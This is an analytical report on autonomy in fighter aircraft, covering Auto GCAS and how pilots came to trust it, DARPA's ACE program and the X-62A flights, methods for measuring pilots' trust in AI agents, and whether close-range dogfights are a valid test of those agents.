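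Kendall argued that the laws of armed conflict already apply, because people are responsible for "creating, testing and putting those machines out and using them". This addresses the worry that nobody would be responsible, but the harder problem is dividing responsibility among the programmer, the tester and the commander. He granted that "we have to figure out how to hold those people accountable" but offered no procedure for doing so. He also conceded that the military had made serious mistakes in counterterrorism operations while trying to follow the rules, and that it would not always be perfect with automated weapons.

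He also argued that an adversary may ignore collateral damage to gain an operational advantage, and that a country that limits itself more strictly could lose. The test pilots at Edwards made a similar point, telling Copp that they knew they might be training their replacements but would not want to face an adversary's AI-flown jets without having their own. This is a reason to develop the software, but it doesn't follow that the software should decide whether to fire. A country could use AI for maneuvering, where the tests suggest speed helps, and leave the decision to fire with a pilot. Valpiani likewise told reporters that such programs could "augment" human functions without necessarily replacing them.

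Shield AI compared its software to the laser guidance kit on a missile. It argued that taking the kit away in the name of human control would leave the pilot with a worse tool, and that civilians would probably suffer as a result. The comparison works for an agent that flies toward a target a person has chosen, as a laser-guided missile does, but not for an agent that decides whether to launch.

The company also said that lawful use requires people to understand what a system can do, how to constrain it and how it might fail. By Valpiani's account, learned agents could not yet meet that condition. He called them "not fully understandable".

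## Automatic ground collision avoidance and how pilots came to trust it

Fighter pilots had let software take the controls years before ACE. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, NASA, the Air Force Test Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system, which entered service eight years before a learned agent flew the X-62A.

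AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons recalled in Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots at first "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft. By the third year of a study of F-16 pilots, their trust was "very high and universal", according to his 2021 slides, *Trust Research in AFRL*. The slides list ACE and the F-35's version of Auto GCAS as examples of AFRL's work on trust.

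### How the system works

Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Singletary and colleagues note that such crashes are the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts their share at 75 percent.

The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

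1. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffer, the system leaves the pilot alone and starts again.
4. If the path only just clears it, the system rolls the jet until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the jet is safe, the system returns control to the pilot.

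Two arrows on the pilot's head-up display, called chevrons, move toward each other as an Auto GCAS activation gets closer. Like Auto GCAS, the Guardrails software that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A keeps predicting an escape maneuver, but it takes control gradually rather than all at once.

Suppose an F-16 is upside down in a 30-degree dive at 800 feet per second, about 545 miles per hour, and its pilot is unconscious. The jet loses 400 feet of height per second. If it needs one second to roll upright, the roll costs 400 feet. Pulling up at $n$ g from a dive angle $\gamma$, at constant speed $v$, then costs

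$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1},$$

which is about 650 feet at 5 g. The system therefore has to act by the time the jet is 1,050 feet above the ground, 2.6 seconds before impact. The whole recovery takes a little over four seconds. (A real jet needs more height, because the g takes time to build up.)

In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the recovery needs about 3,000 feet. A system that always acted at 3,000 feet would save the pilot in both dives, but in the shallower one it would step in almost five seconds early, when a conscious pilot might be lining up a shot at a ground target.

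### Why preventing crashes came third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers ranked three principles: first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and then to avoid collisions. The order makes sense because a system that wrongly acts could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened, while one that wrongly does nothing leaves the pilot no worse off than without it.

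*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that follow from this order. The system must not activate during aerial refueling or landing, when the jet is flying too slowly or at a very high angle of attack, or when a part the system relies on has failed. A slow jet can't pull 5 g, for example, so the predicted recovery would be wrong. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, and turn the system off. The designers accepted that each of these exceptions leaves some way for the jet to hit the ground.

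Because pilots could switch the system off, false alarms were the main threat to its usefulness. If, hypothetically, a pilot needed rescuing on one flight in 100,000 and the system activated needlessly on one in 1,000, there would be 100 needless activations for every rescue. A pilot who flew 2,000 times would expect two needless activations but have only a 2 percent chance of ever needing the system, so many pilots would probably switch it off.

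Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They often gave false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot. Lyons and colleagues add that a disoriented pilot may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

To find out how late a recovery has to start, the developers asked pilots to fly toward the ground in various conditions and pull up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. This gave the developers a "nuisance budget", the time from when pilots stop finding a recovery premature to the last moment when the jet's best possible recovery would clear the ground. If the budget were one second, a recovery from the 30-degree dive would have to start between about 1,450 and 1,050 feet. Errors in the map, the jet's measured position and the predicted path would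 all have to fit within those 400 feet.

Earlier developers had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Lyons and colleagues write that measuring it by time instead allowed a single equation to approximate the latest acceptable moment to intervene. They also found that pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive. A gentle recovery has to start much earlier, because at 2 g the jet in the example would need about 2,900 feet to recover instead of 1,050. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus among researchers that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive".

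### Saves and misses

The Air Force began retrofitting its Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s with automatic ground collision avoidance in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It pulled the first pilot out of a steep dive during a strafing attack, in which a pilot fires the gun at a target on the ground. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* places this save in Syria.

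The best-documented save was on May 5, 2016. A trainee from an allied air force, call sign Ocho, passed out during a practice fight, and the system rolled his F-16 upright and pulled it out of its dive. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he remembers thinking he was waking up in bed, then hearing his instructor screaming "recover, recover" in his helmet. He needed perhaps 30 seconds to get the jet under control.

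The official count has grown slowly:

- Four pilots by about August 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*.
- Eleven pilots and ten aircraft when a national commission on military aviation safety published its report in 2020, according to AFRL.
- Twelve pilots and 11 aircraft on AFRL's undated page about the system.
- Thirteen pilots and 12 aircraft in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated.

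The last three counts each have one more pilot than aircraft, probably because one of the jets was a two-seater. Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. That was easy when a trainee was unconscious, but harder when a pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

The system could not help pilots whose jets didn't have it yet. A pilot named LaCourse died in an F-16 crash in the month of the first save, when the Air Force had only just begun the retrofit. Other crashes happen in conditions where the system is not allowed to act. None of the counts above comes with a list of crashes that happened with the system installed and switched on.

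AFRL writes that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues write more precisely that its designers meant it to prevent up to 98 percent of historical incidents. The figure is therefore a design goal measured against past crashes, and the system's service record is much too short to confirm it. Even 12 saves with no misses would show only that the system works at least 78 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

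Auto GCAS then spread to other fleets. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL, and Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that installation on the F-35A began seven years ahead of schedule. The U.S. Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel signed a contract in December 2026, worth tens of millions of dollars, to equip its F-16s with the system. The U.S. Air Force is working on a version that prevents midair collisions and another that prevents both midair and ground collisions, according to Air Combat Command.

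### What changed pilots' minds

Lyons and colleagues first interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards, for 20 to 60 minutes each, about why they trusted or distrusted the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued its reliability in testing, the chevrons, and the recovery maneuver, which matched their own training. But test pilots see a new system's failures and fixes up close, so their views may not have been typical of pilots in general.

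Between 2015 and 2018, researchers followed F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons through surveys and interviews. They asked how the pilots' opinions had formed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed how they flew. Lyons gives these results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
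| Trust | Varied widely, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | "Very high and universal" |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to the confusion. Some units flew with it switched off, and some turned it off for formation flights. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless found that pilots generally trusted it appropriately. They kept a healthy skepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware, which damages trust less than believing the basic idea is wrong.

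Real saves built much of the remaining trust. Lyons calls the video of a student's save, probably Ocho's, the "tipping point" of the second year. By the third year, a save of a student and an instructor had "sealed the deal". The video let pilots watch a jet like their own dive at the ground and recover, which reliability figures could not show them.

Pilots also learned what an automatic recovery felt like by trying it thousands of feet above the ground. The F-16 has a button that starts the recovery on demand, and instructors began telling pilots to use it in training. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a flight on which the crew rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet and started a 30-degree dive before the pilot pressed the button.

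Trust kept rising in the third year even though a fix for a new kind of nuisance activation, which had worried pilots in the second year, was still only "coming". This complicates the test pilots' view that false alarms matter most. Pilots seem to have tolerated activations they could explain. According to Lyons, they could understand and predict the problem and had some control over the system. Most activations were also not credited saves, since a third of the 77 pilots surveyed is about 26, twice the 13 pilots in Lockheed Martin's count.

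*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), which analyzed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how much they used it. Ease of use had a weaker, indirect connection. That fits the importance of the saves, although a survey taken once can't show whether belief in the system led pilots to use it or the reverse.

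The three-year study can't separate the causes of rising trust either. While saves accumulated, engineers used the researchers' findings to improve the system, and instructors added it to the curriculum. The samples also shrank each year. If skeptical pilots were the ones who dropped out, trust would appear to rise more than it did.

Trust is calibrated when pilots' reliance on a system matches how well it works, and high trust isn't necessarily calibrated. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground, and Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, pilots were using them in strafing training and in operations, which Lyons counts among the signs of acceptance. This might mean that pilots avoided the ground better, or that they had started treating a last-second rescue system as an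 aiming aid, but the slides don't show which.

### How far the comparison with AI pilots holds

A pilot can state what Auto GCAS does in one sentence because people wrote its rules, but nobody can do this for the neural networks that flew the X-62A. This difference is important because much of the growth in pilots' trust in Auto GCAS came from understanding the system.

Auto GCAS also acts for only a few seconds. An agent that issues ten commands a second issues 3,000 in a five-minute fight. Each command changes the situation for the next, so the agent's errors have far more time to build up.

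Pilots could object to the timing of an automatic recovery but hardly to its purpose, because they never want to hit the ground. A dogfighting agent has to balance the value of a shot against the danger of taking it, and a pilot may disagree with its choice. The close head-on attacks by Heron's AlphaDogfight agent are an example.

Finally, the ground doesn't react to the aircraft, so engineers can test recoveries across a defined range of speeds, dive angles, bank angles and weights. With ten values of each, a simulator can run all 10,000 combinations, and flight tests can then check the most difficult ones. The height needed to recover usually changes smoothly between neighboring test points, so good results at two of them are some evidence about the conditions in between. An opponent can react to every turn, so a good result in one fight is much weaker evidence about the next. *Certifiable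 Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) predicted that autonomous systems would be hard to verify.

The designers' first principle, to do no harm, is also hard to apply to an AI agent. Auto GCAS can avoid doing harm by staying out of the way, since the pilot is already flying. An agent that is flying the jet can't do that. On the X-62A it can hand control to the safety pilot, but an uncrewed jet has nobody aboard to take over.

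Some of these lessons also apply to AI pilots. An agent could have a display like the chevrons that shows where it is about to fly. Engineers could generate it by running a copy of the network a few seconds ahead in simulation, though its accuracy would depend on how well the simulation predicted the opponent. Developers could also measure pilots' comfort limits for close passes, as Auto GCAS developers did for dives, and let pilots start the agent from safe positions until its maneuvers become familiar. Familiarity would help with maneuvers like the one in Have Remy, where an agent rolled right and pushed to go left.

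Evidence as clear as the collision avoidance system's saves will be harder to get for AI dogfighting. Pilots can easily see the value of a recovery from a dive, but a good turn by an AI in a dogfight doesn't prove that a human would have lost. DARPA also kept the scores of the 2023 fights secret, so pilots outside the program had no results to discuss.

Auto GCAS resembles the X-62A's safety trips more than it resembles the AI agents. Both use simple rules to detect danger and take control away. A needless trip on a test flight spoils only a test point, so engineers could set cautious limits and accept the false alarms. In combat, a needless trip could mean losing the fight, so the designers of a combat system would have to work out for themselves how many to allow.

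## Measuring pilots' trust in an AI that flies their aircraft

Researchers learned how F-16 pilots felt about Auto GCAS by asking them, year after year. ACE needed a faster method because a dogfight lasts only minutes, a pilot's trust may rise and fall several times during it, and pilots can't fill in a questionnaire during a nine-g turn. ACE's researchers therefore looked for signs of trust in pilots' physiological responses and in their behavior, such as where they looked and when they took back the controls.

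### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Much of this research uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability is essential because a person who loses nothing when the agent fails has no need to trust it. Experimenters can't observe an attitude directly, so they mostly observe reliance under risk, or whether a pilot leaves the agent in control when its mistakes could do harm.

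Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides on SoarTech's work, describes it as how well the agent performs in a given situation, or how well people perceive it to perform. Calibration brings trust into line with actual performance. Taylor borrows a test for it from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, which compares three probabilities:

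- $P_{auto}$, the agent's real chance of success
- $P_{trust}$, the pilot's estimate of that chance
- $P_{man}$, the pilot's own chance when flying by hand

The pilot overtrusts the agent when

$$P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

and undertrusts it when

$$P_{trust} < P_{man} < P_{auto}.$$

Suppose an agent is circling with its opponent and would win 80 percent of such fights, while the pilot would win 60 percent. If the pilot estimates the agent's chance at 75 percent and lets it keep flying, the pilot's trust is calibrated, even though the estimate is slightly low. (These numbers are made up.)

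Later the opponent gets behind the jet. The agent escapes from this position only 30 percent of the time, while the pilot would escape half the time. But after watching the agent win all morning, the pilot puts its chance of escape at 70 percent and doesn't take over. This is overtrust, and it leads to what Taylor calls misuse, meaning deferring to the software when one shouldn't.

Undertrust might appear in a head-on pass that the agent would win 70 percent of the time and the pilot 50 percent. The pilot dislikes how the pass looks, estimates the agent's chance of winning at 40 percent and takes over. Taylor calls this disuse.

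The test ignores the reason for having the agent, which is to free the pilot for other work. Relying on a slightly worse agent can therefore be the right decision. If the freed attention is worth $b$, in the same units as the chance of winning, the pilot should leave the agent in control whenever $P_{auto} + b > P_{man}$, where $P_{auto}$ and $P_{man}$ are the agent's and the pilot's chances of winning. With $b$ at 0.1, an agent that wins 55 percent of its fights is a better choice than a pilot who wins 60 percent. In a jet with the pilot aboard, $b$ can't be very large, because the pilot may die if the agent loses.

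### A pilot with two jobs

ACE planned for the pilot to direct a wider battle while an AI agent flew the aircraft in combat. At a DARPA presentation, Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer with a doctorate from the University of Iowa, said this makes the pilot a "fighter manager" who "is actually putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm" (*UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, Corridor Business Journal).

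This division of work let the researchers measure trust by how often a pilot looked at the dogfight. Each look takes attention away from the wider battle, so a pilot who trusts the agent should look less often. Javorsek's slides *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), which date from after he managed ACE, describe the method as dividing the pilot's attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, and tracking the pilot's eyes with equipment on the helmet.

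### The flights in Iowa

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, directed by engineering professor Thomas Schnell, used its sensor-equipped L-29 jet trainers for the experiments. DARPA's test flights with the L-29s took place in March 2021. A safety pilot moved the controls to follow the AI's commands, according to *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article on the program. When a pilot looked outside the cockpit, the researchers interpreted it as checking on the AI.

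*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios, or vignettes. In each vignette, the pilot did a mission manager's task while monitoring an AI agent that flew the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and task performance. The Test Pilot School paid for the work and provided the pilots.

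Highland and colleagues identified three possible indicators of trust that a computer can calculate during the flight:

- whether the pilot disengages the agent
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot checks on the agent
- the pilot's workload

A simple version of the cross-check ratio divides the time a pilot spends looking at the fight by the time spent on the mission task:

$$C = \frac{t_{\text{fight}}}{t_{\text{task}}}.$$

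In a 90-second fight, a pilot might look at the mission display for 60 seconds, at the opponent for 20, and elsewhere for ten. The ratio of time on the opponent to time on the display is then $20/60$, or about 0.33. A second pilot who looks at each for 40 seconds has a ratio of 1, and on this measure trusts the agent less. The ratio doesn't reflect how a pilot spreads the looks over the fight. Ten two-second looks at the opponent and one 20-second look give the same 0.33, although the pilot who takes the single look leaves the agent unwatched for much longer at a stretch.

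Questionnaires, the traditional way to measure trust, supported the three indicators. This is useful because researchers can measure the indicators without pausing the fight. But if pilots misjudge their own trust, an indicator that agrees with their questionnaire answers will repeat the mistake.

Highland and colleagues measured trust but left classifying it as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust to future work. Eye tracking alone can't make that distinction, because a ratio of 0.33 may be appropriate for an agent that wins nearly every fight and reckless for one that often flies into the opponent's sights. Researchers would also need to know the agent's and the pilot's actual chances of success in each vignette.

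### What a disengagement means

Developers of self-driving cars also count disengagements, but as a measure of the car. Javorsek notes that companies reported their progress as miles driven per disengagement, with a person on board who could take over. He proposed a similar figure for combat aircraft, hours per disengagement, but warned that the Air Force had almost no hours to count. The car companies had driven hundreds of millions of miles with thousands of vehicles, while the Air Force had the X-62A, to which ACE planned to add two L-39s. Javorsek wanted to collect thousands of hours by turning whole squadrons of crewed jets into test aircraft for autonomy.

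The same count can't measure both the agent and the pilot's trust in it. Suppose the agent makes $e$ mistakes per hour that call for a takeover, the pilot catches a share $c$ of them, and the pilot also takes over needlessly $f$ times per hour. The rate of disengagements is

$$r = c\,e + f.$$

If an agent makes two such mistakes an hour and a trusting pilot catches half of them, $r$ is 1 disengagement per hour. Now consider a better agent that makes one mistake every two hours, flown with a wary pilot who catches every mistake but also takes over needlessly once every two hours. $r$ is again 1, so it doesn't distinguish a pilot who trusts a bad agent too much from one who trusts a good agent too little. If a pilot never intervenes, $r$ is 0 even when the agent is dangerous.

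To separate the terms, someone has to review the recordings, judge whether each takeover was necessary, and find the moments when the pilot should have taken over but didn't. That is feasible for nine pilots but would be a great deal of work for the thousands of hours that Javorsek had in mind.

### Trust or overload

A pilot may ignore the dogfight out of trust or because the other task leaves no time to look. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, write that workload, fatigue and awareness of the situation often affect measures of this kind. Combining the indicators helps:

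| Looks at the fight | Mission task | Workload | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Done well | Moderate | The pilot relies on the agent |
| Rarely | Done badly | High | The task has swamped the pilot |
| Often | Done badly | High | Distrust, or an alarming fight |
| Often | Done well | Low | The pilot has attention to spare |

Some cases in the table remain ambiguous. In the third row, a pilot may be right to watch a dangerous pass closely, and would do so even with a trusted human at the controls. In the fourth, the pilot may be enjoying the view of the fight. An experimenter could play back the recording afterward and ask why the pilot looked up at a particular moment, but the answer would depend on the pilot's memory.

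Pilots' workload can change for reasons other than trust. Thompson's master's thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (2022), which Schnell supervised, investigated which phases of a fight raise or lower a pilot's workload while an AI flies. The possible factors included the distance between the aircraft, their relative position, the number of tasks, and the information on the displays. If workload rises whenever the jets come close, researchers have to compare pilots at the same distance before they can interpret high workload as distrust.

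### Nine test pilots and a person at the controls

Nine pilots are a small sample for this kind of statistics. A correlation between, say, their cross-check ratios and their questionnaire scores has to be at least 0.67 to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. If every pilot flew all nine vignettes, there were 81 runs, but runs by the same pilot resemble each other, so they carry much less information than runs by 81 different pilots would. The threshold of 0.22 that applies to 81 independent observations would therefore be too low.

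The participants were also unusual in being test pilots, who practice watching unproven equipment and taking over when it fails. They may check on an agent more often than a squadron pilot would, or at better moments. The Auto GCAS studies give some reason for caution about generalizing from test pilots, because ordinary F-16 pilots' trust in that system varied widely at first, when test pilots already had detailed reasons for their opinions.

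The greatest weakness is probably that participants knew a qualified pilot sat in the other seat, whatever they believed about who was flying. Their lives did not depend on the algorithm alone, so if they relaxed, they may have been trusting that pilot. A safety pilot who carries out an agent's commands by hand would also hold back the most dangerous ones, so participants were unlikely to see the behavior that most deserves distrust. Nor can a person follow ten or more changes of command per second by hand, so the flying that participants judged was smoother or slower than the agent's own.

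Experimenters can't easily remove this protection, because an unproven agent needs a safety pilot. They can show pilots an agent that fails badly in a simulator, but the pilots have nothing to fear there. The L-29 was a reasonable compromise for a first measurement because it offered real g, a real opponent and real airspeed.

### SoarTech's model and cockpit displays

SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's trust research with Collins Aerospace, the Iowa laboratory and Raytheon, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). It modeled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and their physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the agent could do, a comparison that Highland and colleagues also did not make. The groups worked together, so their results are not independent.

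Taylor describes the intended system as a loop:

1. Sensors such as heart-rate monitors and eye trackers, along with the pilot's behavior, give a running estimate of trust.
2. A separate program estimates the agent's trustworthiness from how it did in similar situations before.
3. The system compares the two.
4. If they differ, the display changes what it shows in order to raise or lower the pilot's trust.

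The second step is difficult because ACE's teams changed their agents almost daily, so most of the record of similar situations came from earlier versions of the agents.

SoarTech built three cues into a virtual-reality copy of a fighter pilot's helmet display, which kept them in front of the pilot's eyes wherever the head turned:

| Cue | What it showed | Pilots' early reactions and problems |
|---|---|---|
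| Situation | Whether the agent considered itself offensive, neutral or defensive, and the trend | Pilots found it useful; some wanted it only when defensive |
| Win estimate | The chance of a win in the next 30 seconds, for example 75 percent | Hard to compute, and useless unless reliable |
| Maneuver | Direction and strength of the g to come in the next seconds, with a voice warning above a threshold | Not fully working at the evaluation |

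Like the chevrons of Auto GCAS, the maneuver cue shows the pilot what the jet is about to do. Taylor expected the cue to be more useful in a real jet, where the pilot feels the g-forces.

Pilots need evidence that the win estimate is accurate. Engineers could check it by collecting the moments when the display read 75 and counting how often a win followed within 30 seconds. With 200 independent moments, chance alone would move the result by about three percentage points. But readings one second apart in the same fight cover nearly the same 30 seconds, so collecting 200 independent moments would take many fights, all with the same version of the agent. Even a perfect estimate gives the pilot only $P_{auto}$, and the pilot still has to judge $P_{man}$ without help.

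The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so SoarTech's team concluded that the display has to slow the changes down. The resulting delay matters most when the fight changes quickly. If a display shows the average of the last five seconds and the agent's chance of winning suddenly drops from 75 to 25 percent, the display still shows 50 percent after two and a half seconds and takes all five to reach 25.

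SoarTech depended on the agents' developers for much of its data, which was not equivalent across agents. Taylor adds that a poor display can lower trust in an agent that performs well, and that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the software.

### The simulator event and the planned X-62A flights

DARPA announced in February 2023 that the Test Pilot School had hosted an ACE "Trust Capstone" in simulators in late January. It was meant to gauge "pilot-agent alignment", presumably how well the agents' behavior matched what pilots expected or wanted. Trust-calibration flights in the X-62A were to follow later that year.

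DARPA does not appear to have published results from the simulator event or announced that the trust flights took place. The September 2023 dogfights did provide data on one of Highland's three indicators. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent.

The lack of interventions by the safety pilots is weak evidence that they trusted the agent. Their job was to watch it, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they also had a wider battle to manage. They could distrust the agent thoroughly, watch it closely and still never find a reason to intervene. Frank Kendall's ride in May 2024 is also weak evidence of trust, because his only part in each fight was to hand control to the agent.

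### Telling the pilot when to look

The Iowa research continued with ACE funding. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system designed to calibrate how pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent for safety and doing their other tasks. During live air combat maneuvers, participants did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without the system, while agents were "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

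Task performance and trust rose and workload fell when the system was on. This is encouraging, because the prompts could have added to a busy pilot's workload.

Prompts could reduce a pilot's workload. Suppose a computer sounds a tone after the pilot has ignored the fight for 30 seconds when the jets are three miles apart, but after only five seconds when they are within 3,000 feet. The pilot can then forget about the fight between tones. A pilot who has to remember to look up will do so too often in a quiet fight and too seldom in a dangerous one.

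The pilots may have gained confidence in the agent by seeing it at the right moments. They may also have relied on the system to warn them, which would make them more comfortable with any agent, good or bad. A rise in trust counts as better calibration only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. An experimenter could test this by running the comparison with both a good agent and a poor one. A system that calibrates trust should raise trust in the good agent and lower it in the poor one.

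Prompts also make the cross-check ratio unreliable as a measure of trust, because a pilot who looks up at every tone is following instructions. Researchers would have to count only unprompted looks or go back to questionnaires.

Engineers can instead adapt the software to the pilot. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety barrier that adjusts the system's behavior to the operator's measured attention. In a dogfight, for example, an agent might stay 3,000 feet from its opponent while the pilot is busy and close in once the pilot looks up. This would suit a training flight, but in combat it would give the opponent an advantage whenever the pilot looked at the mission display, which under ACE's plan is most of the time.

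### Inferring trust from the body

Eye tracking can show where a pilot looks but not why, so some researchers hope to measure trust more directly through signals from the heart, skin and brain. Rindfuss and colleagues tested this approach on 12 people, none of them in an aircraft. The participants watched a simulated system sort satellite images by whether they showed troop movements, and could review its reasons before accepting its answer. The system was right 67 percent of the time in some sessions and 84 percent in others, and it used either terse or natural language.

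The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and button clicks, and asked participants to report their trust on a sliding scale. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the reported trust from the other data. On trials it had not seen, the model reached a $Q^2$ of 0.64, where

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}.$$

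Here $y$ is the reported trust, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A model that always guessed the average would score about 0, and a perfect model would score 1. At 0.64, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ times the usual spread in the reports. If reports typically vary by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the prediction is typically off by about 12 points. That would be accurate enough to detect a collapse in trust but too coarse for small adjustments.

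The 2,304 observations came from the same 12 people, 192 from each, and so did the unseen trials. Rindfuss and colleagues say that future work should test the model on new participants. Fighter pilots would be difficult to assess because pulling g changes their heart rate and breathing whether or not they trust the agent.

Biometric data can also be hard to collect in a cockpit. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator. Each directed four simulated uncrewed jets in attacks on air defenses. A wrist device was supposed to collect biometric data, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection and the experimenters made mistakes, so they kept only pilots' heart data. Scielzo and Lin both work for the training company CAE USA, which paid for the study.

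Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of a message about whether a decision had been right with their heart rates at other times. The averages, on a logarithmic scale, were −0.03 and −0.01, with a spread of about 0.28. The difference is statistically significant but is only 7 percent of the spread, far too small to infer a pilot's trust at any given moment. At most, it shows that heart rate responds to news about a decision, which is not the same as a change in trust. Scielzo and Lin call the link preliminary.

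Their simplest measure worked much better. Pilots rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet widget, which blinked if 45 seconds passed without a rating. Ratings averaged 3.8 in the missions where the system's recommendations were good, at least at first, and 2.4 in the others. This is evidence that people can report their trust while they work, at least when they can glance at a tablet every 45 seconds.

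Scielzo and Lin also found that a change in accuracy partway through a mission did not significantly change trust, and concluded that first impressions matter. The evidence for this is modest, because the three recommendations that formed the first impression were also the majority of the five. If the finding holds for dogfights, though, pilots who saw an agent fly well in its first fights would be slow to notice if an update made it worse.

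Larger samples of trust data come from elsewhere in the US military. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a center for measuring calibrated trust. Short, Cady and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army laboratory working with the center collected trust data from more than 80 soldiers, in settings from table-top exercises to mock combat. The soldiers were judging AI-enabled weapon systems on the ground, where researchers can recruit dozens of ordinary users. Only a few pilots at a time can ride in a jet flown by an AI agent, and so far most of them have been test pilots.

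## Whether close-range dogfighting is a valid test

A test is valid to the extent that success in it predicts success at the task people care about. American missile tests before the Vietnam War were very poor predictors of combat results. They suggested that the radar-guided AIM-7 Sparrow would bring down its target 71 percent of the time and the heat-seeking AIM-9 Sidewinder 65 percent. Over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, the figures were 8 and 15 percent, according to *Air to Air Report*, a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Designers had built the missiles to hit large bombers at high altitude, but crews fired them at small fighters turning hard at low altitude.

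A pass tells us something only if agents that would fail at the real task usually fail the test too. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})},$$

where a good agent is one that would do well at the real task. Suppose half of all agents are good, and nine in ten of those pass. If only three in ten poor agents pass, a pass raises the chance that an agent is good from 50 to 75 percent. If eight in ten poor agents pass, it rises only to 53 percent. (The numbers are made up.)

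Officials and companies have treated ACE's dogfights as evidence about three tasks:

- flying a jet safely while a learned agent controls it
- winning a close fight against a human pilot
- fighting a modern air battle, with many aircraft, long-range missiles and jamming

The same flights can test one task well and another poorly. The Test Pilot School mostly makes claims about safe flight, while Shield AI's 99.9 percent win rate is a claim about winning fights. Frank Kendall was talking about war when he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons.

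### The case for dogfights

DARPA chose dogfights partly because they are easy to score. A computer can score millions of simulated fights without an expert, but someone would have to judge whether a pilot did well on a patrol in which nobody fires.

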